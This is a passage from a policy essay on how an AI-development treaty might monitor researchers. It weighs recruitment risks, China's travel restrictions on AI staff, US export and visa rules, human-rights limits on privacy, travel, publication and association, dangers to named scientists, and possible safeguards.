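Treaty monitoring could frighten researchers in a way that the China Initiative did not, because the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow Chinese officials to interview them in the United States. A Chinese-born engineer in California whose parents live in Shanghai might fear that the US government would suspect her if she answered freely, and that Chinese officials would pressure her parents if she didn't. She might well leave AI research, or the country, to avoid the interview.

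### Experts without jobs

A research ban could make people available for recruitment even if nobody monitored them. After the Second World War, the Allies banned rocket research in occupied Germany, and West Germany still did little of it around 1960. Egypt hired several hundred German and Austrian specialists to build missiles and aircraft. Some of the leading rocket engineers in Egypt's program came from a research institute in Stuttgart.

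Israel tried to frighten the German engineers away from Egypt's missile program with threats and with letter bombs that killed several Egyptian workers and maimed a German secretary. West Germany offered the engineers well-paid jobs at home. Most had left by the mid-1960s, and Egypt never developed a working guidance system for its missiles. The threats and the job offers overlapped, so historians cannot separate their effects. The engineers were plainly willing to work for pay, and others besides Egypt could have hired them.

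Grants to Soviet weapons scientists addressed the same danger, that scientists would go to work for foreign weapons programs. Those who received grants were less willing than those who didn't to consider working in Iran or North Korea. AI specialists would have better civilian job prospects than either group, and a foreign government trying to recruit them would need chips as well as researchers.

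Still, a covert program would need to recruit only a few researchers. If a treaty put 3,000 specialists out of work and 1 percent accepted a secret offer, 30 people would join, enough to lead a program in which newcomers or AI systems did much of the engineering. The offer would most likely come from their own government, because they would not have to emigrate to accept it and could tell themselves that they were serving their country.

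Government work would normally have to compete with better jobs. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a secret American AI project might require months or years of background checks, possibly polygraph tests, and continual monitoring after hiring. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University, predicted that engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. But if a treaty banned frontier training at startups, a government willing to break the treaty might be the only employer still offering that work.

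Monitoring could reduce the risk that displaced researchers join state programs if it helped them find permitted work before those programs recruited them. It could do little for people who stayed off the register because they feared being treated as suspects.

### China's controls on AI staff

China's government was tightening its control over leading AI researchers before any treaty existed. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that officials had told founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, without banning such trips outright. In March 2026, according to press reports, China stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it investigated the company's sale to Meta. Manus had started in China and moved to Singapore. China later ordered Meta to undo the $2 billion purchase.

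By May, some AI staff at private Chinese firms needed permission to go abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The restrictions covered founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials reportedly chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. Some engineers previously had to report their trips but did not need approval. China's industry ministry did not respond to questions, and nobody has published the list or its criteria.

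The government published the rules that took effect on 15 September, so they are easier to examine. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) presents them as general rules to standardize border procedures and protect travelers' rights and national security. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) has the Chinese text and a translation. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central departments may stop a citizen from leaving if he has broken export-control, technology-trade or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.

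Huiyi Song and Chenxi Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that that clause requires a violation. They write that officials may not bar anyone from leaving solely because of an occupation or employer. The Japanese trade-control organization CISTEC, however, thinks the clause gives a clear legal basis for exit bans on national security grounds even when nobody has broken a specific law such as the export-control rules.

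The text of Article 4 favors the lawyers' reading, but the dispute may matter little in practice because an older law already lets central departments stop people from leaving if they may endanger national security or interests. The new rules require officials to give a barred person written reasons and explain how to appeal, except where this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. An AI researcher might therefore never learn why she could not leave. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders would have to see actual cases to learn how widely China applies the rules.

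Later that month, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval even for short trips abroad, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Officials had notified several people and planned to add more, but it was unclear whether the family rule would apply to all restricted staff. The report treats these requirements as separate from the published regulation, which has no general approval system for AI researchers.

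The controls have not stopped people from leaving. Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, which appeared after the September changes, reports that Chinese founders are still moving to Singapore, though more discreetly. Some set up companies with both Chinese and foreign founders. Others arrive with little more than an idea, giving up Chinese grants to build outside the country from the start. A verifier who watched only China and the United States would miss these people.

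### Does foreign monitoring cause state control?

The Chinese restrictions are reportedly meant to keep technology and skilled people from reaching the United States. China would have had reason to impose them even if no foreign service had compiled a watch list. The restrictions are therefore evidence that a government may control AI experts it considers valuable, but not that monitoring under a treaty would make it do so.

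A government could still react the same way to a verifier. Rules against leaks apply equally to an engineer who sells her company's code and one who reports a treaty violation. If China learned that American intelligence had a list of 500 Chinese researchers, it could use the list to decide whose travel to restrict next. A more accurately chosen list would be more useful to Chinese officials.

A state may isolate its experts when they are in physical danger, as Iran reportedly did. In 2007 the UN Security Council sanctioned named Iranian scientists and officials, including Fereydoon Abbasi and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Abbasi survived a bomb attack in 2010, and assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020. Israeli strikes killed Abbasi and other nuclear scientists in June 2025. *The Telegraph* later reported that Iran had moved most of the surviving scientists from their homes and universities to secure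 locations. Iran was responding to attacks rather than inspections, but it had also accused the IAEA of leaking scientists' names, and another government might see a treaty's register of researchers as a target list too.

A register could also give governments more control at home. A government could use its domestic agency's records to enforce the ban, but a dishonest one could also use them to choose staff for a covert program, and would have official contact with every candidate.

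### What travel restrictions hide

Travel restrictions, whatever their purpose, make a verifier's work harder. An AI researcher who cannot leave the country cannot speak out while abroad, as Vladimir Pasechnik did in France. Restrictions on family members can deter even researchers who do travel. A researcher attending a conference in Vancouver is less likely to seek asylum if her husband and children were refused permission to come with her.

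Her absence from the conference would also be weaker evidence that she had been recruited. In the earlier example, a warning sign appeared in 60 percent of recruits and 10 percent of other researchers, and 11 percent of those flagged were involved. If the sign is absence from foreign conferences, and officials refuse permission to half of the researchers who would otherwise have gone, whether or not they are recruits, the absentees include 80 percent of recruits and 55 percent of everyone else. The share of absentees who are involved then falls to 3 percent.

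A government could go further and let covert staff travel while keeping innocent researchers at home. An intelligence service that still treated staying home as suspicious would then suspect the wrong people. The travel restrictions reportedly apply to people whose work officials consider important, so the experts most useful to a covert program may be the hardest to tell apart from their colleagues by travel alone.

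The travel-approval list could also help a verifier, because it shows which researchers the Chinese government considers important. It would be a better starting point for a treaty register than counts of papers or citations. China might refuse to share the list, but negotiators could still ask that anyone who needs permission to travel because of AI work also appear on the register. Inspectors would then have grounds to ask about a restricted researcher who was missing from the register.

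### American controls on people

The United States mostly restricts what researchers may learn or do, and does not require AI staff in private companies to get permission for foreign trips. Under its "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's country. An American chip company may need a license before a Chinese engineer in its California office can see certain designs. The rule exempts permanent residents and people with asylum or refugee status, and does not cover published research.

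Another rule restricts Americans' work abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a license before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. The Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. *The Wall Street Journal* identified at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 Chinese chip companies. These employees had to consider whether to keep their jobs.

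Not everyone chose the United States. Gerald Yin, who worked in Silicon Valley for many years before founding the chip-equipment company AMEC in Shanghai, had been an American citizen, but AMEC's 2024 annual report listed him as Chinese. He may have had other reasons for changing his citizenship, but a country that makes experts choose between it and their careers will lose some of them.

Visa rules affect people earlier in their careers. Since June 2020 the United States has refused entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that it believes support China's military. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The Carnegie Endowment lists tighter visa restrictions and better jobs at home as two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers are staying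 in China. An investor cited by Báo Mới thinks working at DeepSeek can now offer as much prestige as working at OpenAI.

Security vetting would exclude still more people from a government program. AI Frontiers notes that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China by some measures, and that investigators might be unable to clear many of them. A secret American project would therefore probably rely heavily on US-born engineers. American agencies that focused on Chinese-born staff, as the China Initiative did, would be looking for treaty violations among the people least likely to work on such a project.

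### Ways to reduce the pressure

Paying displaced experts to do permitted work would do the most to keep state programs from recruiting them. West Germany's offers to its engineers suggest that specialists may prefer a decent job at home to a risky one elsewhere. Governments could fund work on medical models, the safety of existing AI systems, or the verification tools the treaty would need. They should make these offers before the ban takes effect, because after a year without work a researcher may have accepted another offer.

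However, researchers paid to test large models would keep many of the skills that a covert program would want. Moving them into an unrelated field would let those skills fade, but they might refuse, and it would waste their knowledge. The best compromise is probably technical work that needs little compute and is done alongside many colleagues, some of whom would notice if a researcher began spending time on something else.

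Researchers would also need to remain free to change jobs. A treaty could require an employer to report a move within, say, 30 days, without giving anyone the power to forbid it. If an agency had to approve each move, researchers would have a strong reason to stay off the register, and a government could use refusals to steer experts into its own institutes. With reporting afterward, monitors might learn of a move up to a month late, but that matters little when a training run takes many weeks to prepare.

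Travel would be harder to protect, since China is unlikely to lift its restrictions for the sake of verification and human rights law already allows limits on the right to leave a country. A more modest rule might require states to tell the verifier how many registered researchers they had stopped from traveling, and to let each one attend an interview in a neutral country at least once every two years. This would preserve some contact even if researchers still couldn't attend ordinary conferences.

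Equal treatment would reduce the risk of driving researchers away, as Qian was driven away. The register should list people based on their work, such as helping to run training above a certain size, and never on their nationality or ancestry. A neutral official at interviews would also help Chinese-born engineers who fear for relatives. Officials could still apply these rules unequally, because they decide whom to question further. The domestic agency could publish the national origins of the people it questioned and how many cases it dropped, so that others could detect a pattern like the one in the China Initiative.

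A verifier could also examine organizations before individuals. It would start with a company's chips, electricity, budget and declared projects, then ask about any team whose work did not match what it found, and question particular people only if the team's answers did not resolve the discrepancy. Most researchers would never become suspects, and the verifier would name fewer people whom a government might hide or a rival might recruit.

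This approach would work poorly against a state that spread its covert program over many organizations. The verifier would still need to interview a random sample of registered researchers to have some chance of finding such a program. Random selection would also let a researcher attend the interview without her employer, colleagues or government concluding from her selection that she was under suspicion.

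## What rights would monitoring put at risk, and what safeguards could limit the harm?

Inspectors who question a researcher at random take away some of her privacy, even if they don't suspect her of anything. A treaty might also require her to report a new job or submit a paper for review, and foreign officials would have her name on file. Human rights law lets governments impose such burdens within limits.

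The main source of those limits is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It protects privacy (Article 17), the freedom to leave any country (Article 12), expression (Article 19), association (Article 22) and equality before the law (Article 26). A government that restricts these freedoms must generally meet tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. Legality requires a public law clear enough to limit what officials can do. Necessity requires that the restriction serve a legitimate aim, such as national security, and that no milder measure would achieve it. Proportionality requires that the benefit outweigh the harm to the people affected.

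The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has little force in the two countries that would matter most. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that people could not rely on it directly in American courts. American researchers would depend instead on the US Constitution, which a treaty cannot override, as the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). China's constitution also guarantees free speech and private correspondence, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law that violates those guarantees.

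### Privacy

Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with a person's privacy, home or correspondence. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the covenant, considers even a lawful intrusion arbitrary if it is unreasonable in the circumstances. The table applies the three tests to measures a treaty might include, assuming a register of 5,000 people.

| | Employer's declaration | Yearly interview | Continuous monitoring of devices |
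|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors receive | Name, employer, role and project | About an hour of answers | About 2,000 hours of activity a year, more if it covers personal devices |
| Legality | A law can list the required facts | A law must fix the topics and the penalty for refusing | Hard to define, because software records whatever the person does |
| Necessity | Strong | Doubtful, since a random sample might be enough | Weak for most people |
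| Proportionality | Acceptable if the list stays secure | Acceptable for people with frontier experience | Acceptable only on work systems, at a few employers |

The declaration is the easiest measure to defend. Employers already send tax offices their employees' names, addresses and pay. Inspectors need names, rather than a headcount, to choose whom to question and to compare the register with a watch list.

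Interviewing everyone every year is harder to justify. Suppose 20 of the 5,000 people on the register have joined a covert program. If inspectors question a random tenth of the register each year, they have an 88 percent chance of interviewing at least one of the 20. They could still miss the program, because most recruits would lie and a state could leave others off the register. Questioning everyone would give inspectors more answers to compare, but it would solve neither problem. A treaty could therefore start with a sample and add interviews where the answers conflict.

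Criminal penalties would complicate the interviews. If restricted research were a crime, an American researcher could invoke her Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate herself and refuse to answer questions about it. Her government could then require her to answer by promising not to use her answers against her. But that promise would not bind a Chinese prosecutor if she later visited Shanghai.

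Monitoring the devices of 5,000 people would collect about 10 million hours of activity a year. If the software wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 days of each person's work, officials would have a manageable five false alarms to check per working day. The more serious objection is that anyone recruited for secret work would do it on another computer, so the software would mainly monitor people who obey the rules.

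Scher proposes such software only for the work devices of high-risk researchers and organizations, and suggests automating the analysis to protect privacy. He acknowledges that putting outside inspectors in charge of the software would be new. This version might pass the necessity test at a company whose permitted work closely resembles banned research, but monitoring personal phones and homes almost certainly would not.

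The best reply to the privacy objection is that people in other dangerous fields accept more intrusive monitoring than this. Some American nuclear weapons workers undergo yearly psychological evaluations and random drug tests. But they knew the rules when they took the job, while AI researchers would have chosen their field before the rules existed. A treaty could reduce this unfairness by letting people leave restricted fields and, after a few years, come off the register.

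Spying faces fewer legal limits than a register does. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. An American service compiling a watch list of researchers in China would have similar freedom under the Constitution, and China's services would hardly be more restricted. A treaty is more likely to limit how governments use such a list than how they compile it.

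### The right to leave a country

Governments might want to restrict experts' travel to keep them from joining a covert program abroad. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows restrictions that are necessary for national security, but the Human Rights Committee has said that stopping people from leaving a country merely because they hold state secrets fails this test. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Russia had refused a former employee of a rocket developer a passport for foreign travel. The court noted that he could have passed on secrets without leaving the country.

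That reasoning is less convincing for AI researchers, because tacit knowledge can't be sent by email. An expert who moves abroad can teach a team things it couldn't learn from her documents. This is the strongest argument for exit controls, but a state can take the milder step of making it a crime to work in any country for a covert program and requiring experts to report foreign jobs, while leaving them free to travel.

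American passport cases from the 1950s show how easily officials can mistake a person's opinions or acquaintances for dangerous conduct. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the State Department had refused passports to Rockwell Kent, an artist, and Walter Briehl, a psychiatrist, over alleged communist beliefs and associations, and because they would not sign statements about party membership. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that travel is part of the liberty the Constitution protects and that Congress had not authorized refusals on these grounds. The Court did not decide how far Congress could restrict travel.

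On the same day, the court ruled for the physicist Weldon Bruce Dayton in *Dayton v. Dulles* (1958). Dayton had applied for a passport in 1954 to take a research post in Bombay. Officials refused, citing his association with people they suspected of belonging to the Rosenberg spy ring, and relied partly on a confidential file that he was not allowed to examine. The regulations required the appeals board to take into account that he could not answer evidence he had not seen, but gave him no way to see it.

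The suspicion had some basis. Dayton's friend Alfred Sarant, who had lived in his house and then next door, had spied for Moscow. Soon after the FBI began questioning Sarant in 1950, he fled to Mexico with Dayton's wife, and he later designed computers in the Soviet Union. Dayton denied having visited a building the spies used, but the secretary of state found that three witnesses contradicted him. None of this proved that Dayton himself had spied, and he waited four years for a ruling. The justices never decided whether the secret file had made his hearing unfair.

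In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a passport ban on members of communist organizations because it restricted travel "too broadly and indiscriminately". But in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), it let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. An American travel ban on everyone with experience training frontier AI models would resemble the ban in *Aptheker*, while a ban on one engineer who had already helped a covert program would be closer to Agee's case. China's travel restrictions on AI staff face no comparable court review.

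### Publishing and doing research

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to share information across borders. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires states to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. The United States has ratified only the first covenant, and China only the second.

The closest American precedent for restricting whole areas of research is the Atomic Energy Act. Under this law, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Such information is usually called "born secret", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Scher cites the rule as a precedent for stopping AI methods from spreading.

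The government tested the rule in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. The magazine said the information was already public, but the physicist Hans Bethe, a government witness, said the essential design was not. Judge Robert Warren doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that would fail.

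Warren blocked publication because of what he called a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would infringe its freedom of speech, but a later court could correct him. A mistake in the magazine's favor might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. Supporters of an AI treaty could make the same argument, since Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent risk of human extinction unacceptable.

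The argument is serious, but it could justify almost any secrecy if officials alone judged the danger. Warren could rely on a specific statute and sworn statements from experts on both sides, and the case concerned a weapon that several countries had already tested. Congress has passed no similar law for AI, and experts disagree about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic.

Secrecy also failed in this case. After other publications printed the information, the government dropped its lawsuit and the article appeared in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. No higher court ruled on whether the "born secret" rule can constitutionally be used against a magazine.

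Computer code raised a different question because people can both read it and run it. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department classified it as a munition and told him he needed an export license to publish his code, his instructions or his paper, though it later exempted the paper. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one.

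The panel reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in code much as mathematicians do in equations, so the government needed strict safeguards if it wanted to license publication. Officials had to decide within a short, fixed time, a court had to be able to review the decision quickly, and the government had to go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules instead allowed unlimited delay once officials referred an application to the president, and gave applicants no access to the courts. The dissenting judge thought that most people wanted encryption code to run it, not to read it, and that exporting it was therefore conduct rather than speech.

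Bernstein's victory did not last as a precedent. The court withdrew the ruling in September 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case, the digital rights group EFF reported. The government then loosened its rules before the rehearing could take place, according to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to. A judge dismissed the case in 2003 after officials said they would no longer enforce parts of the rules, McCullagh (2003) reported. A similar case brought by the law professor Peter Junger had more lasting influence. In a comment on LinuxSecurity, Junger called the Sixth Circuit's ruling the leading decision that the First Amendment protects computer programs.

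These cases suggest how an American court might treat Scher's proposal that high-risk researchers submit their results for review before publication. The court would probably strike down a law that let the agency delay a paper indefinitely. A law that gave the agency, say, 30 days to approve a paper or ask a court to block it would be more likely to survive, especially if it named the banned methods. Even then, researchers might avoid permitted topics for fear of delay. The panel in Bernstein's case found that some cryptographers were already censoring themselves.

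Limits on experiments would be easier to defend than limits on papers. A training run uses chips and electricity and produces a working system, so governments can regulate it much as they regulate work with dangerous viruses. But a treaty that restricted only experiments would still let researchers publish more efficient training methods, which a covert program could use. Negotiators would have to decide whether preventing this justifies censoring research papers.

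### Association and ancestry

A cluster of missing colleagues is one of the best clues an analyst can have to a covert program. But applying the same reasoning to an individual can lead to guilt by association, as it did for Dayton.

The FBI's surveillance of physicists shows that monitoring can be abused and produce poor results. Agents followed J. Robert Oppenheimer for years, opened his mail and tapped his phones, largely because he had communist friends and relatives. During the 1954 hearings on his security clearance, the bureau listened to his conversations with his lawyers and passed information to Lewis Strauss, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, who wanted him removed. In 2022 the Energy Department voided the commission's decision to revoke his clearance, citing a flawed process.

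Investigators devoted enormous effort to Oppenheimer, a famous man with suspicious friends, but the FBI never proved that he had spied. Two less conspicuous physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, gave Moscow the bomb's design. They went undetected until after the war, when American codebreakers read old Soviet cables.

American law offers some protection against forced disclosure of associations. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's membership lists, because members who had been publicly identified had faced threats and lost jobs. A treaty should likewise not require researchers to report membership in professional societies, unions or protest groups. If a cluster of researchers looks suspicious, a verifier can question their institution about its projects without treating any of them as a suspect.

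Ancestry can distort suspicion in the same way. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, was suspected of giving China nuclear secrets. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling restricted data, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologized for the way the government had held him. Part of this pattern later recurred with university scientists under the China Initiative.

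Article 26 forbids discrimination on grounds that include race and national origin. Treating people differently can be lawful if the criteria are reasonable and objective, such as whether someone has run large training clusters. Many of the people listed for monitoring would still be Chinese-born, because many AI researchers are. That would not in itself be discrimination, but a rule that exempted citizens and covered foreigners doing the same job probably would be.

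### Physical danger

A privacy violation can embarrass a researcher or lose her a job, but for Iran's nuclear scientists, being known to a foreign government has sometimes been fatal. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four people linked to the country's nuclear program. Iran blamed Israel, as it did for the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020.

Many more scientists died after Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London, reported that Israel had killed 11 senior nuclear scientists in the 12-day war. Dnevni avaz's *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale nuklearne naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije*, which relays a report by *The Telegraph*, puts the toll at more than 30 researchers. The larger number may include junior staff. *The Telegraph* also reported that Israel had a list of about 100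 scientists, and the newspaper obtained the names of more than 15 survivors on it.

Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the scientists who were killed had no military affiliations. An Israeli analyst told *The Telegraph* that surviving scientists were adapting missiles to carry nuclear warheads. The laws of war protect civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and Red Cross guidance generally treats weapons research as too remote from the fighting to count as direct participation.

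#### Did inspectors' information expose the scientists?

On 10 June 2025, Iran's Fars news agency quoted an unnamed intelligence source as saying that the IAEA had given Israel the names of scientists who were later assassinated. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* relayed the claim. Fars published it three days before Israel attacked Iran, so the claim can only refer to earlier killings.

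Iran said it obtained the evidence from a secret Israeli archive. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* shows some of the documents, which Iran presented as proof of ties between Israel and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA. Israel is a member of the agency, so contact between the two is normal. To support the charge, Iran would need to show that inspectors passed on a name that Israel did not already have.

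Iran had made similar accusations before. Fereydoon Abbasi, then Iran's nuclear chief, once said that "terrorists" might have infiltrated the IAEA and that its reports contained details useful to saboteurs. Western diplomats dismissed this as an attempt to distract from a site that inspectors wanted to visit, according to Deccan Herald. In a 2016 dispute over Iran's plans for its nuclear program, the agency denied leaking information, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security*. That denial therefore does not cover the later charge about names.

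Israel had other ways of learning who the scientists were. UN sanctions had publicly named some of them in 2007, and Israeli agents stole a large Iranian nuclear archive in 2018. In August 2025 Iran hanged a nuclear scientist, Roozbeh Vadi, for allegedly giving Israel information about colleagues who died in the war. Outsiders cannot check that conviction, but Iran's courts did blame an insider. There is no public proof that inspectors supplied any names, but the possibility cannot be ruled out.

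There is better evidence that the IAEA can't keep all its information secret. In 2012 hackers published the contact details of more than 100 scientists associated with the agency, which confirmed that the details came from an old server, according to DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012). The agency's confidential reports go to all member states and often reach the press, as Iran International noted in 2021. The Associated Press saw one in November 2026 on the day the agency circulated it.

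Iran will not discuss resuming inspections while the American president threatens further attacks, according to that report, described in Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors have not had access to the bombed sites since June 2025. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and stressed that the agency must keep its work confidential. The danger is real, though Tehran may also be using it as an excuse. Violence against the people inspectors need to question can therefore also end the inspections.

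Publishing names can also endanger people on the other side. Iran claims to have revealed the identities of 189 Israeli nuclear and military experts, though Ynet's *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files* reports that nobody has independently verified the claim.

A register of AI researchers could become a target list for similar reasons. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence could kill everyone, and their enforcement measures include disrupting its development "if needed". A government that shared this fear and believed a covert program was close to building superintelligence might consider killing the program's leaders. A treaty should forbid attacks on researchers, though a government that thought it was preventing extinction might ignore the ban.

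### Safeguards and their conflicts

Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could misuse his mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. He thinks whistleblowing poses minimal risk but that other measures would need extremely careful design. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they expect less of this risk from it than from continued AI development. That comparison depends on a forecast, but monitoring would burden the people on the register from the first day.

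Narrow coverage would do the most to limit the harm. A register of 5,000 people with frontier experience is easier to justify than one of 70,000 conference-goers. But the smaller register would miss newcomers, and a short list of the most valuable people is more useful to an assassin or a recruiter than a long one. A government would also need to resist adding names for convenience. Scher and colleagues want the research limits they propose to be narrow but expect that those limits may eventually expand.

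Without time limits, the register would grow even if the field did not. If 500 people left frontier work each year, the register would contain 5,000 former researchers after ten years, compared with about 1,500 if entries expired after three years. Expiry would remove some of the history analysts need to notice unusual careers, but skills a researcher has not used for years are also less useful to a covert program.

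Judicial approval would suit searches and intrusive monitoring better than it would suit routine declarations. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a warrant for a challenge inspection if the owner refuses consent. But judges who hear only the government's side seldom refuse. From 1979 to 2012, the US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of about 34,000 applications, though officials withdrew or changed some weak ones first. A treaty court should appoint a lawyer to argue for the absent researcher. That lawyer would need to see the evidence, which an intelligence service might abandon rather than share.

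The right to challenge a listing creates a similar conflict, because telling a real recruit that she is on a watch list would warn the covert program. The UN faced this problem with its list of suspected al-Qaeda supporters. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's freeze on one listed man's assets because he had not been told the evidence against him. The Security Council then created an independent ombudsperson to review listings, and most reviews completed since have led to the person's removal. A verifier could keep its watch list secret as long as nobody on it suffered consequences. Before a government denied someone a visa or a job because of the list, it would have to tell that person the main reasons and let an independent reviewer see the rest.

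Keeping researchers' names in one office and their work records in another, with a code linking the two, would reduce the damage from a leak. If each office had a 10 percent chance of a serious breach within ten years, and the breaches were independent, the chance of both would be 1 percent. However, someone who saw the work records and knew that a 200-person company had hired a chip specialist in March could probably guess which record was the specialist's. The draft agreement would also send everything its technical body learns to the United States and China, which would undo the separation.

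Monitoring work systems instead of private life would protect families, friendships and political activity. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that courts must check whether an employer told staff about the monitoring and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. But work systems also contain complaints about managers and messages between potential whistleblowers. The monitoring software should therefore report only signs of restricted research, and the verifier should have a reporting channel that the employer's software cannot monitor.

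A home-state observer at an interview may protect a witness or silence her. Letting each witness choose whether to have an observer would not solve this. Most of the Iraqi scientists whom inspectors approached in 2003 did not agree to be interviewed alone, and if only some witnesses agreed, their government would know whom to suspect. A better rule would give every witness an observer for most of the interview, then require ten minutes with a neutral lawyer in the observer's place. Nobody outside the room would know whether a witness had used that time to disclose anything.
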